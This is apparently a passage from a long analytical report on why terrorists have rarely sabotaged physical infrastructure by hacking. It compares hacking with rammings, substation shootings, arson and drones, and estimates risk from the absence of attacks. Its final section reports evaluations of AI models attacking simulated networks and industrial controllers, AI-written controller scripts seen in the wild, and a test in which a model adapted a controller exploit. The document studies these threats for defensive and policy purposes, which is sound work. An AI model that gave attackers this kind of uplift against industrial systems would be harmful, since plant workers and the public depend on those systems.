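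### Cars without hackers

In July 2015 two researchers showed that they could disable a Jeep on a highway from miles away. On 14 July 2016, Mohamed Lahouaiej-Bouhlel drove a 19-ton truck into the crowd at a Bastille Day celebration in Nice, killing 86 people and injuring more than 400 in a little over four minutes. The attack required no hacking. He had rented the truck for a few thousand euros and had visited the area 11 times in the preceding days.

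Jenkins and Butterworth's dataset lists 270 ramming attacks on the public worldwide from 2013 to July 2025, with 480 deaths. It leaves out attacks on soldiers and officials, on people the driver knew, and on the American protests of 2020. Most of these attacks were not terrorism. The deadliest recent one was in Guangdong, China, where a man angry about his divorce settlement drove into people exercising at a stadium. Drivers who had no known motive or seemed mentally disturbed carried out about 77 percent of the rammings recorded in rich countries outside Israel since 1964, but caused only 37 percent of the deaths.

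CTC Sentinel's *Into the Crowd*, by Alexandre Rodde and Justin Olmstead, counts 18 terrorist rammings in Western countries between January 2014 and March 2025. They killed 152 people, more than half of them in Nice. Over the same period, terrorists killed nobody by hacking a car. Jihadists carried out 15 of the rammings and right-wing extremists three. Two thirds of the attacks killed someone, and only one injured nobody. The attackers owned or rented 16 of the 18 vehicles and stole the other two.

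On 1 January 2025 Shamsud-Din Jabbar, an American army veteran with an Islamic State flag on his truck, drove into people celebrating the New Year on Bourbon Street in New Orleans. He killed 14 people, then opened fire before police shot him dead. He had rented the truck, an electric Ford pickup, through a car-sharing app. It had the networked computers that worry car-security researchers, but Jabbar used it only for its weight and speed.

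Simple attacks are also easier to copy. In September 2014 an Islamic State spokesman told supporters who had no bomb or bullet to use a rock, a knife or a car. Within weeks a Canadian supporter ran over and killed a soldier, but the next terrorist ramming in the West did not come until January 2016. Rammings there peaked at seven in 2017, after truck attacks in Nice and at a Berlin Christmas market. Rodde and Olmstead concluded that a successful attack predicted further attacks better than a leader's appeal did. Anyone can copy a ramming from the news, but no terrorist has carried out a deadly hack that others could copy.

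Few people have used even the simplest weapon in an attack. Jenkins and Butterworth asked why rammings had not multiplied as hijackings did around 1970, and suggested that the danger to the driver might be the reason. About 27 percent of the attackers they recorded died. Substitution can help explain why a terrorist uses a car rather than a computer, but it doesn't explain why there are so few terrorists. Bruce Schneier pointed to that scarcity when discussing why there had been no second 11 September.

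### Gunfire and arson on the grid

The power grid is a better comparison than the car because hackers and people with guns or fire have both attacked it and wanted, or at least caused, the same result.

On 16 April 2013, someone with a rifle fired about 120 shots into the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, disabling 17 transformers and causing about $15 million in damage. Officials rerouted electricity and prevented a major blackout, according to Marketplace (2023). Utility Dive reported that the FBI thought the attacker was most likely a disgruntled former employee. Nobody claimed the attack for a political cause, so it did not meet the bureau's definition of terrorism.

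On 3 December 2022, gunfire at two substations cut off power to about 45,000 customers in Moore County, North Carolina. Crews replaced the damaged equipment and restored power five days later, according to ENR's *Duke Restores Power, Hardens Grid After Substation Attack* (2022). A woman died after the outage interrupted her oxygen treatment. *Moore County substation shooting attack still unsolved 3 years later* (George, 2025) reported that investigators had no new leads. It is not known whether the motive was political.

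In September 2025 arsonists burned cables in south-east Berlin and cut off power to about 50,000 customers, some for around two and a half days. On 3 January 2026 other arsonists set fire to a cable bridge in the south-west of the city. That fire cut off 45,000 households, or about 100,000 people, and more than 2,200 businesses, according to OSW's *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (2026). Seventy-four care homes lost power in freezing weather. The outage lasted about four and a half days and was the city's longest since 1945.

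A far-left group calling itself Vulkangruppe ("Volcano Group") claimed the January attack. It said it had targeted the fossil fuel industry and had not meant to cause a blackout (RTÉ, 2026). Berlin's mayor called the attack terrorism. The arson had a political purpose, but if the group was telling the truth, it is doubtful that the attack meets the test of an aim to frighten the public.

| Attack | Means | Customers cut off | Longest outage | Who did it |
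|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, 2013 | Rifle fire | No major blackout | None | Probably a former employee |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Computer intrusion | 225,000 | 6 hours | Russian military intelligence |
| Moore County, 2022 | Gunfire | 45,000 | About 5 days | Unknown |
| Berlin, September 2025 | Arson | About 50,000 | About 2.5 days | Unknown arsonists |
| Berlin, January 2026 | Arson | Over 47,000 | About 4.5 days | Claimed by Vulkangruppe |

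The hackers in Ukraine cut off power to about five times as many customers as the gunfire in Moore County did, but for a much shorter time. Multiplying customers by hours gives a maximum of 1.35 million customer-hours for Ukraine and 5.4 million for Moore County. The actual totals were lower because some customers got their power back earlier than others. Even if the average customer in Moore County waited only half the maximum time, the total there would still be twice Ukraine's maximum.

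The difference in effort was even larger. The Ukrainian operation took many months and had state backing. Nobody has published what the gunfire or the arson cost the attackers, but the materials probably cost hundreds or a few thousand dollars. Duke Energy (2023), which owns the Moore County substations, told Congress that repairs had cost $4.55 million and that it planned to spend $535 million over four years on substation security across six states. It had no estimate of what the outage cost its customers.

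Simple attacks on the grid can fail, as one did at Metcalf when operators rerouted the power. Only the Berlin attacks are good evidence of what political extremists choose, since an angry employee and an unknown gunman may have had different reasons. But the American cases do show that a terrorist who wanted a blackout lasting days would not have needed a computer.

### Drones, which armed groups did adopt

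Terrorists have not simply stayed with old weapons, since they eventually adopted drones, though not hacked pacemakers. Security analysts had warned about drones for years before that, but little had happened. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, explored using a remote-controlled helicopter in their chemical and biological weapons programme. In 2011 American police arrested Rezwan Ferdaus, who planned to fly three drones carrying explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol. Hezbollah had drones by 2004, but Iran had supplied them. In 2012 a sceptic could have dismissed the threat from terrorists' home-made drones with some justification.

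Islamic State began buying commercial drones in 2014 for surveillance and propaganda films, and by 2016 it was using them to drop explosives. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, counted 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones in the five years to 2025 (*What's driving conflict today?*, 2025). Fifty-eight of them did so for the first time in 2025. In Colombia, ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry counted none in 2023 and 333 in 2025. The African military magazine ADF reported nearly 60 drone attacks by insurgents on the continent in 2025, almost triple the number in 2024.

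Most of these groups are insurgents, militias and gangs fighting in the open. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 percent of attacks took place in the Middle East and North Africa. Terrorists elsewhere have had much less success. *The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026), a Lowy Institute policy brief, describes plots to attack a Pride parade in Phoenix, a power station in Nashville and politicians in Belgium with explosive drones. The authorities stopped all three. The Christchurch gunman flew a drone over his targets in 2019, but carried out the attack with guns.

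Drones take less money and effort than hacking, which explains much of why attackers chose them. Paterson and Khalil note that almost anyone with a credit card can buy a drone. It works on the first day, and the skill of flying it carries over from one target to the next. Nobody sells a ready-made way to wreck a particular chemical plant, and an attacker who has learned one plant must largely start again at the next.

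Small drones also gave armed groups without aircraft a simple substitute for an air force, and these groups had no cheaper one. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, explains that Islamic State could not match the money and weapons of the American-led coalition and used drones to gain some advantage against it. By contrast, a group that wants to stop a pump or black out a district already has simpler methods than hacking.

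Armed groups could also learn to use drones through practice and from one another. Islamic State had territory where it could experiment, a special drone unit, and recruits trained in science and engineering. A drone crew can see at once whether an attack worked and use the same footage as propaganda. Dass reports that Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad region in late 2024, and that the Houthis in Yemen passed drones and expertise to al-Qaeda's affiliates despite their religious differences. Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026), in *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, found that commercial parts, freely available knowledge and informal networks for sharing it had driven the rapid spread of drones in Myanmar.

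Some of these differences may not last. The water controllers that attackers reached in July 2026 were more like drones than Stuxnet was, because utilities used the same devices in many places and an attacker could reuse what worked. Iran also helped Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis build their drone forces, and its hackers could similarly teach allied groups about controllers. Those intrusions still could not deliver explosives to a chosen person, as a drone can. Colombia's experience suggests that adoption could be fast if that changed, so the long period without such attacks is not strong evidence that they will remain rare as they become easier to carry out.

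### What would count against substitution

The claim that attackers choose the simplest method can easily become circular. If we assume that whatever they chose was the simplest option, no choice could prove the claim wrong. To avoid this, researchers have to say beforehand which methods are simpler and predict how attackers will respond when the obstacles change.

If terrorists took up hacking after police had blocked simpler means, that would fit Enders and Sandler's theory, because hacking would have become the best option left. But it would also be strong evidence against the more comforting version of the argument, that easy weapons will always keep terrorists away from computers. The theory itself would be seriously doubtful if terrorists hacked pumps for a small effect while cars and guns were still easy to get, or if they ignored an easy and deadly hack after losing every other option.

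The public record contains no clear case of a terrorist group moving to physical sabotage by hacking because its usual weapons had become harder to use. After 2016, cities installed stronger barriers against trucks. Terrorist rammings in the West became rarer from 2018, which Rodde and Olmstead attribute mainly to the decline of Islamic State. The remaining attackers looked for gaps in the barriers or used other simple weapons. On 25 July 2026, a man drove a van into people near Berlin's Pride celebrations, killing one and injuring 29. In its comment on that attack, ACLED (2026) called rammings and stabbings the dominant methods. The attackers known to have consulted AI chatbots also had conventional bombs in mind.

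Hamas is a harder test of this explanation because Israel had made its border with Gaza very hard to cross and relied on electronic surveillance to watch it, which hackers might have tried to disable. On 7 October 2023, Hamas instead attacked the equipment with commercial drones carrying explosives, delaying Israel's response to the first incursion. This was an innovation, but it used a weapon that Hamas could buy and test.

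The pro-Russian hacktivists who have broken into American water systems come closest to being an exception. If they acted independently, they are political attackers who chose hacking while others could still use guns and arson. But a hacker in Russia cannot easily set fire to a substation in Texas, and an exposed controller may be the simplest American target within reach. The simplest weapon depends on where the attacker is, so their choice is compatible with substitution. Better border security could make hacking more attractive to someone who cannot travel, even if hacking became no easier.

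The lack of a shift to cyberattacks is weaker evidence for substitution than it looks, because no government has blocked cars, knives, guns and fire all at once, so terrorists have always had a simple weapon left. Duke Energy's spending to protect its substations could provide a sharper test, though only for one kind of target. If gunfire stops working there, saboteurs may try to hack the controls, or they may turn to unguarded power lines or to drones, which the Nashville plotter planned to use.

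## How much the absence of attacks proves

No publicly known attack meets all four criteria for a terrorist cyber-physical attack, unless the pro-Russian hackers who spilled drinking water in the United States were acting on their own. How much the lack of a clear case proves about the danger depends on how many chances terrorists have had and on whether the public would have heard of an attack.

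### Fifteen quiet years

Suppose that attacks happen at random, at a steady average rate of λ per year. The chance of getting through T years without one is then e^(−λT). To find the highest rate that still fits the record, statisticians usually look for the λ that would produce 15 quiet years only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−15λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/15 ≈ 3/15 = 0.2

The 95 percent upper bound is one attack every five years. If the true rate were higher, there would have been a better than 95 percent chance of at least one attack by now. The bound comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of years or trials without an event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley about what can be concluded when nothing has gone wrong.

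At a rate of 0.2 attacks a year, the expected number over the next five years is one. The chance of none is e^(−1), or 37 percent, so the chance of at least one is 63 percent. Even after years without an attack, then, one within the next five years could still be more likely than not. The 63 percent is an upper bound rather than a forecast, because it assumes the highest rate consistent with the record.

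A forecast has to weigh all the possible rates. That requires a prior, which is a weight for each rate before looking at the record. A common default, named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, weights each rate in proportion to 1/√λ, so low rates count for more. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Multiply each rate's weight by e^(−15λ), the chance that this rate would produce 15 quiet years. High rates lose almost all their weight.
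2. Add up the results over all rates. The integral is √(π/15).
3. Do the same for 20 quiet years, which gives √(π/20).
4. Divide the second total by the first. The chance that 15 quiet years continue for another five is √(15/20), or 87 percent.

That leaves about a 13 percent chance of at least one attack. Other default priors give different answers. A flat prior, which weights all rates equally, gives 25 percent. Kerman, in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, proposes one that gives 9 percent, and warns that the choice matters most when there are few events.

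Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that people should not rely on defaults when no events have occurred. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that helps radiologists see inside the body. None of the first 167 patients has a serious reaction, so the rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8 percent. But the old agent harmed only 0.15 percent of patients. Starting from that knowledge, Winkler and his colleagues estimate the new risk at 0.022 percent.

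They also show that a high estimate is not always the cautious one. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of being ill was about 2 percent using the upper bound for the false-alarm rate, but 5 percent using their best estimate of that rate. Relying on the upper bound would have made her parents and doctors less worried than they should have been.

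When a chemical dose suddenly jumps at a water plant, an investigator who assumes the highest possible rate of terrorism will be too slow to suspect a tired employee, whose mistake was probably the cause at Oldsmar.

### Counting attacks in place of years

The same calculation can be done per terrorist attack. The 2024 edition of the Institute for Economics & Peace's annual *Global Terrorism Index* drew on more than 66,000 attacks since January 2007. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* lists 2,944 attacks for 2025, a fall of nearly 22 percent, which implies about 3,800 in 2024. That makes roughly 73,000 attacks in 19 years. If none was a cyber-physical attack, the upper bound is 3/73,000, or about one attack in 24,000.

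The limit of 1 in 24,000 attacks looks far tighter than 0.2 a year because it counts every attack as a separate chance to choose hacking, and there were thousands of attacks each year. But it does not imply a much lower risk over the next five years. At the average of about 3,800 attacks a year, it works out to 0.16 a year, the same as dividing 3 by 19 years.

The number of years without a hack could only mean that terrorists were doing very little, but the attack count shows that they carried out tens of thousands of attacks and chose other methods. A per-attack bound also makes the yearly estimate scale with the amount of terrorism. At the 2025 level, the estimate is at most about 0.12 hacks a year, and that limit would double if attacks doubled.

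The bound depends on which count of attacks is used. According to HSToday's *The Crucial Role of Open Source Data in Combating Terrorism*, an American government database recorded nearly 80,000 attacks between 2004 and 2011. The Global Terrorism Database holds more than 200,000 since 1970, according to Our World in Data's *Number of terrorist attacks* (2023). That would lower the bound to 1 in 67,000, but much of the total comes from decades when there was little for a hacker to attack.

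More seriously, these were not 73,000 separate decisions about whether to hack. Only 1 percent of deaths from terrorism in 2025 occurred outside countries affected by conflict, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. Gunmen who storm a village in Burkina Faso have probably not considered hacking its water supply. In the West, the institute counted 32 attacks in 2023 and 52 in 2024. At 40 a year, 15 years would bring 600 attacks and an upper bound of only 1 in 200. That result is much weaker but closer to what American officials were worried about.

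### Reasons to distrust the zero

The 13 percent forecast assumes that the record is complete and that the future will resemble the past. The table shows how the forecast changes, under the same Jeffreys prior, when one of these assumptions fails.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one attack in five years |
|---|---|
| Complete record, steady rate | 13% |
| Half of all attacks stay secret or pass for accidents | 23% |
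| One past case counts after all | 35% |
| The rate doubles from now on | 23% |
| Only the last three years resemble the future | 39% |

Some attacks are mistaken for accidents. Engineers at Maroochy and staff at the Saudi refineries of Petro Rabigh first looked for ordinary faults. But terrorists want the public to know about their attacks. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Defense One that he was "as puzzled as you are" by the lack of attacks. Hayden had seen secret files for years, so this is modest evidence that they did not contain a string of hidden cases, at least until he left office. It seems unlikely that half of all terrorist hacks have stayed hidden, although an attack by a loner who did not claim it might go unnoticed.

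The case most likely to change the count of terrorist attacks is Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a group that American prosecutors say Russian military intelligence directed. If the prosecutors are wrong, the record contains at least one terrorist attack, and the forecast rises from 13 to 35 percent. This disputed attribution affects the forecast more than the choice between most default priors does.

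Between 2022 and 2025, the authorities foiled 68 percent of terrorist plots by adults and 97 percent of those involving a minor, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. If they also stopped 68 percent of hacking plots, they would have a 7 percent chance (0.68^7) of stopping seven out of seven. The absence of attacks is therefore compatible with a few failed attempts. These would probably have come to light, though, because foiled plots tend to end in court. The drone plots in Phoenix and Nashville became public, while the nearest hacking case is still Rajib Karim's offer to disrupt British Airways.

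If one attack in ten succeeds, there should be nine failures on average for each success, and some failures should come before the first success. State hackers have had such failures, including the attack on Kyiv's protective relays and the intrusion into Petro Rabigh's safety system. These cases show that a disaster is physically possible and that a state could cause one. As far as is publicly known, Islamic State's hackers never got beyond websites, social media accounts and lists of names. The lack of terrorist near misses is better evidence than the lack of successful attacks, because near misses should be more common.

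Changed conditions are the best reason to give the older years less weight. A lack of attacks in 2012 is weak evidence about 2027 if hacking has since become easier or more people want to do it. The 2026 campaign against American water systems showed how many controllers anyone could reach from the open internet. Hacking tools also spread. Defense One noted that the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 used tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The Institute for Economics & Peace warned in March that the war with Iran had substantially raised the risk of attacks inspired by Iran's allies, including in Western countries. Its warning was about terrorism in general, though, and Iran itself appears to have carried out the physical hacks that followed.

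### Did the warnings prevent the attacks?

The absence of attacks might also mean that the warnings worked. They led utilities and manufacturers to spend money on security, which may have stopped terrorists. The lack of attacks alone cannot rule this out, since a year without attacks can follow either a useless warning or a perfectly effective one.

The same argument followed the year-2000 computer repairs. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Forecasters predicted failures in systems ranging from payrolls to lifts. Scientific American put the worldwide cost of preparing at more than $250 billion, and other estimates run up to $500 billion. Almost nothing went wrong on 1 January 2000, and Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory".

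The Australian economist John Quiggin had doubted the danger of the Y2K bug in newspaper articles in 1999, so he had a position to defend. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) compared those who had repaired their systems with those who had not. Italy's official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and a British body advised travellers to avoid the country around New Year, but Italy had no serious trouble. Neither did most small firms and schools that had done little to prepare. Quiggin concluded that the repairs had prevented some minor problems but that most of the money was wasted, and that it would have been enough to repair the critical systems and fix the rest as they failed.

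Defenders of the Y2K repairs have several answers. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software makers distributed corrections worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing. Newsday argued that many other countries relied less on computers. Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, compared the spending to fire insurance and called the firms that had skipped repairs lucky. The American government's Y2K council also suspected that small firms fixed failures without telling anyone. In surveys before 2000, more than 70 percent of companies had reported glitches that the public never noticed.

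Quiggin replied that Italy was full of computers, and that waiting for failures was a reasonable policy if a firm could repair them before anyone noticed. He also asked why Australia had not simply waited for the worldwide corrections, but somebody had to write them first. His comparison therefore shows that much of the local checking was unnecessary, but not that the whole effort was.

Quiggin also made a mistake that anyone with a record of zero might make. Gartner, which later forecast deaths from hacking, had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur in 1999. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so Quiggin took zero as the best estimate for 2000. With nearly twice as many failures expected in 2000, the Jeffreys calculation would have given about a 40 percent chance of at least one critical failure. He was right about the outcome, but 1999 was weaker evidence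 for it than he thought.

For terrorist hacking, the nearest equivalent to Italy is the water utilities that ignored the warnings and left their controllers exposed. Terrorists could have used the same openings as the hackers of 2023 and 2026 but apparently did not, so good security cannot explain why they left small targets alone.

The comparison with Y2K is limited because a date error affects every neglected computer on the same night, whereas an exposed pump is safe until somebody chooses to attack it. Some fixes also protected people who had taken no precautions. For example, when the mobile network blocked the route hackers could use to reach Fiat Chrysler's cars in 2015, it protected drivers who had never heard of the flaw.

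If security stopped terrorists, investigators should also have found them inside company networks, blocked at the controls or under arrest with plans of a plant. They have found state hackers in such places many times. Comparing the number of attacks before and after security improved would help too, but Weimann and others had already counted zero in 2004, before most of the spending on industrial security, so the number could not have fallen.

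On this evidence, the warnings do little to explain why there have been no small terrorist hacks. They may have helped to prevent a large one, since refineries and grid operators have better defences and few groups would survive long enough to get through them. Intelligence agencies could settle more of this by publishing how many terrorist intrusions they have found in industrial networks, even without names or places.

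### When someone says "it has not happened yet"

- Ask exactly what has not happened, who would have had to do it, and whether a single disputed case would change the count.
- Find out how many years or attempts the zero covers, and divide 3 by that number to get the highest rate it allows.
- Turn the rate into a chance over a definite period, and ask for a best estimate as well as the worst case.
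- Consider whether you would have heard about an attack, and whether the attacker would have wanted you to.
- Look for failures and arrests. A dangerous method that people are really trying should produce some.
- Check what has changed since the quiet years began, and count only the years that still resemble the present.
- If someone credits the warnings, look at what happened to the people who ignored them.

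## What AI changes for attackers

The best reason to give the quiet years less weight is that attackers now have AI models that can write software, read manuals and work through long tasks alone. Terrorists who wanted to sabotage machinery by hacking used to face five barriers: they had to get into the network, learn how the plant worked, pay for the work and find people willing to do it, and attacking with a car or a rifle was easier. AI has lowered some of these barriers much more than others.

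AI matters to attackers to the extent that it provides uplift, an increase in their chance of success. A model provides no uplift if it writes a script the attacker could have downloaded, and close to none if it gets the attacker into the office network but the attacker then fails to disrupt the machinery.

### Breaking into company networks

The evidence is strongest for the first barrier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new AI models and builds simulated networks for them to attack without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

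Eight months later, two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, a much harder network, in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The network had stronger security, and its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates an office network, not a power plant (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

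The fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

A real intruder has to avoid detection, and AI's progress there looks slower. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws. It scored 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52 percent, up from 51 percent, and it did not succeed against any fully hardened target. An attacker who wants to study a plant for months has to evade detection throughout.

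AISI also tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the length nearly triples in a year, and at the second it grows almost sixfold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models had since exceeded both trends, though it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend.

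Still, much of this skill was unnecessary for the physical attacks of 2026. The hackers who disrupted American water systems in July often found controllers on the open internet with weak or missing passwords. AI makes more difference against a company that has fixed these weaknesses.

### Why a constant share of flaws means more attacks

AI also helps people find flaws in software. VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws, counted more than 100,000 new ones in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. It attributed most of the rise to AI. Clubic, a French technology site, reported the figures in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

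A steady 1.4 percent share means 700 exploited flaws out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000. If each exploited flaw leads to as many break-ins as before, the number of break-ins doubles too. Attackers also seem to have kept up with the growing total. If they had only had time to exploit 700 flaws a year, the share would have dropped to 0.7 percent when the total doubled.

The number of attacks does not have to follow the number of exploited flaws exactly, because hackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. The share for 2026 could rise, since attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in autumn. Most of the flaws are in ordinary software, so they mainly help an intruder reach the office computers rather than the pumps.

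### The August warning about controllers

The main official evidence that AI is being used in industrial hacking is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, a US government warning issued on 19 August 2026 by the NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy and EPA. Siemens is one of the largest makers of programmable logic controllers (PLCs), and factories, power companies and water utilities all use the S7 series.

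The agencies observed hackers searching the internet for exposed or badly protected Siemens controllers in the United States. The hackers used AI to turn public information about known weaknesses into scripts, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts could read and change a controller's data and program.

The agencies inferred from this that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such tools. They gave no figures for either reduction. The inference is plausible, but the same hackers might have made the tools more slowly without AI, and the advisory cannot show how many of them lacked the skill to do so.

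The agencies also judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance, meant to build skills and prepare for later disruption. They called it "an active threat" and listed damaged equipment and safety incidents among the possible consequences. They did not report any sabotage, so the activity does not add a case to the incident record.

They did not name a culprit either. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, discussed the warning alongside the July water attacks, in which Iranian hackers targeted several makes of controller, including Siemens. A connection is possible, but there is no public evidence that the July attackers used AI, and since so many of the controllers were badly protected, the attackers hardly needed it.

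One earlier case seems to have gone further. Dragos investigated an intrusion at a city water utility in Mexico in which an AI model identified and assessed the control systems and then targeted them, though that is still well short of controlling them. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* calls it the first documented AI-assisted attack on operational technology. The model apparently picked out the control systems as worth attacking, whereas many hackers who break into office networks would have ignored them.

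How much these cases matter depends on what attackers still have to do after the reconnaissance. Brian Proctor, who runs the industrial security company Frenos, told Greig that the August activity was the first half of an operation and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done." He also thought the barrier had shifted from expertise to time.

Proctor is likely right about small disruptions, but past attacks suggest he is too pessimistic about large ones. The Russian hackers who blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 had spent years inside the networks of Ukrainian energy companies, and their attempt to cause lasting damage still failed at the last step.

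A review by the Russian security company Kaspersky supports that distinction. It covered about forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026, most of which were the usual ransomware and deceptive emails. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) explains that the few damaging attacks differed from the rest because the attackers understood the machinery. One such attacker destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. The replacements did not match the originals, so engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

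### How well AI understands a plant

Researchers have tried to measure whether AI can supply that understanding. AISI's simulated industrial network, Cooling Tower, requires a seven-step attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* used it, along with the simulated company, to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing the models could use added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

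None of this settled the question about machinery. Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, but AISI said it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with the controls. In May a newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be between about 7 and 65 percent. AISI cautioned that its evidence did not show how the models would perform against defended systems.

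Booz Allen, a US consulting company that does much of its work for the government, let AI models attack industrial systems with real equipment in an isolated laboratory. Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios, although the systems were unfamiliar, and found another way when blocked. They got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The Russian hackers who caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine needed about five months for roughly the same stage.

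Those two times are not fully comparable, because the Russian hackers were working inside several large companies and trying not to be noticed. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) also reports that the models moved physical equipment, but moving a machine is much easier than getting past its safety system and breaking the machine. Still, the test seriously challenges the idea that an unfamiliar plant will delay an attacker for months.

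Frenos tested planning rather than action. In October 2026 Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported on its study of ten AI models, which included 2,520 attempts to write a complete plan for attacking an industrial system. The success rates varied enormously:

| Models | Share of attack plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Three best models | About 90% |
| Three models that Frenos considered frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
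| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model made 252, enough to rule out luck as the explanation for such large differences in score. The meaning of the scores is much less certain. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test or find out whether the three best are on public sale. Frenos also sells security testing to the kind of company such results would alarm.

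Most importantly, the study measured plans, not physical effects. Frenos gave the models information about the target and asked them to put together the steps of an attack. Collecting that information is much of a real attacker's work, as Green and colleagues found even in their own laboratory.

An attacker also has to recognise which plans are good. Judging by its score, the best open-weight model would produce three or four working plans out of ten, but the attacker would not know which ones. Someone who knew the plant could tell, but anyone else would have to try them on the real system, where a failed attempt may set off an alarm. Harry Thomas of Frenos thought better tools around the models would have raised the scores, so the results may understate what AI can do for a skilled attacker.

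In early September, Forescout, another industrial security company, published the most detailed test. Its researchers had earlier written an attack that took over one model of controller, and they asked Anthropic's Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. They gave Claude the original attack, the second controller's software and the controller itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first version they used, could only crash the device. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded after a session of 8 hours 32 minutes that cost $535.74.

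Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude could not build the attack by itself and needed a researcher to point out what to exploit and how. Forescout accepted that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI. Once the hard part was solved, though, Claude wrote two working programs for the controller in 12 minutes. These were harmless and only made the controller send a signal.

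When the researchers then asked Claude for something more ambitious, one of its attempts permanently destroyed the controller. A terrorist might accept that outcome, but destroying a controller usually just stops the process, and the operators notice at once. A similar shutdown exposed the intruders at Petro Rabigh.

Both versions of Claude were already behind the strongest models when Forescout published the test, so newer models would probably need less help. The test also involved a rare and difficult kind of attack. In August, experts told Sabin that AI had not fundamentally changed how hackers get into industrial systems, but had cut the time and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said that attackers might once have had to buy a controller or study its manuals.

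AI therefore seems to have lowered this barrier unevenly. Manuals describe what a controller does and how to communicate with it, and a model can now explain this to almost anyone. But details of a particular site, such as how much pressure an old pipe can take or which valve an engineer bypassed last spring, may not be written down anywhere a model can read.

### What happens to the cost

Cheaper skill should make hacking more attractive, and the earlier example with invented numbers allows a rough check. The conventional attack had an expected net return of $540,000. The hack cost $250,000, including $180,000 for four skilled people, and the risk of capture added an expected loss of $150,000. To match the conventional attack, the hack would have to bring in $940,000 on average. If success is worth $2 million to the group, that requires a 47 percent chance of success, compared with the 10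 percent assumed in the example.

| Change to the example | Chance of success the hack needs |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| AI does all the skilled work for free | 38% |
| The hack costs nothing at all | 35% |
| AI does the skilled work, and also raises the conventional attack's chance from 50% to 60% | 48% |

Free labour lowers the chance of success a hack needs to be the better choice by only nine points. AI would mostly have to raise the hack's actual chance of success, from 10 percent to nearly 40, and the tests do not show that it can do that at a defended plant. A chatbot can also help someone plan a bombing, and if it raises the chance of success there by ten points (last row), that cancels the whole effect of free labour.

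Many terrorist cells still couldn't afford the attack in this example. Even without wages, equipment and practice would cost $70,000, seven times what most of the European plots in Oftedal's study cost. Attacks on exposed controllers were already cheap, but AI may shorten the preparation. CyberAv3ngers took 18 months to prepare, and a newcomer with AI-written scripts could presumably do it in much less time.

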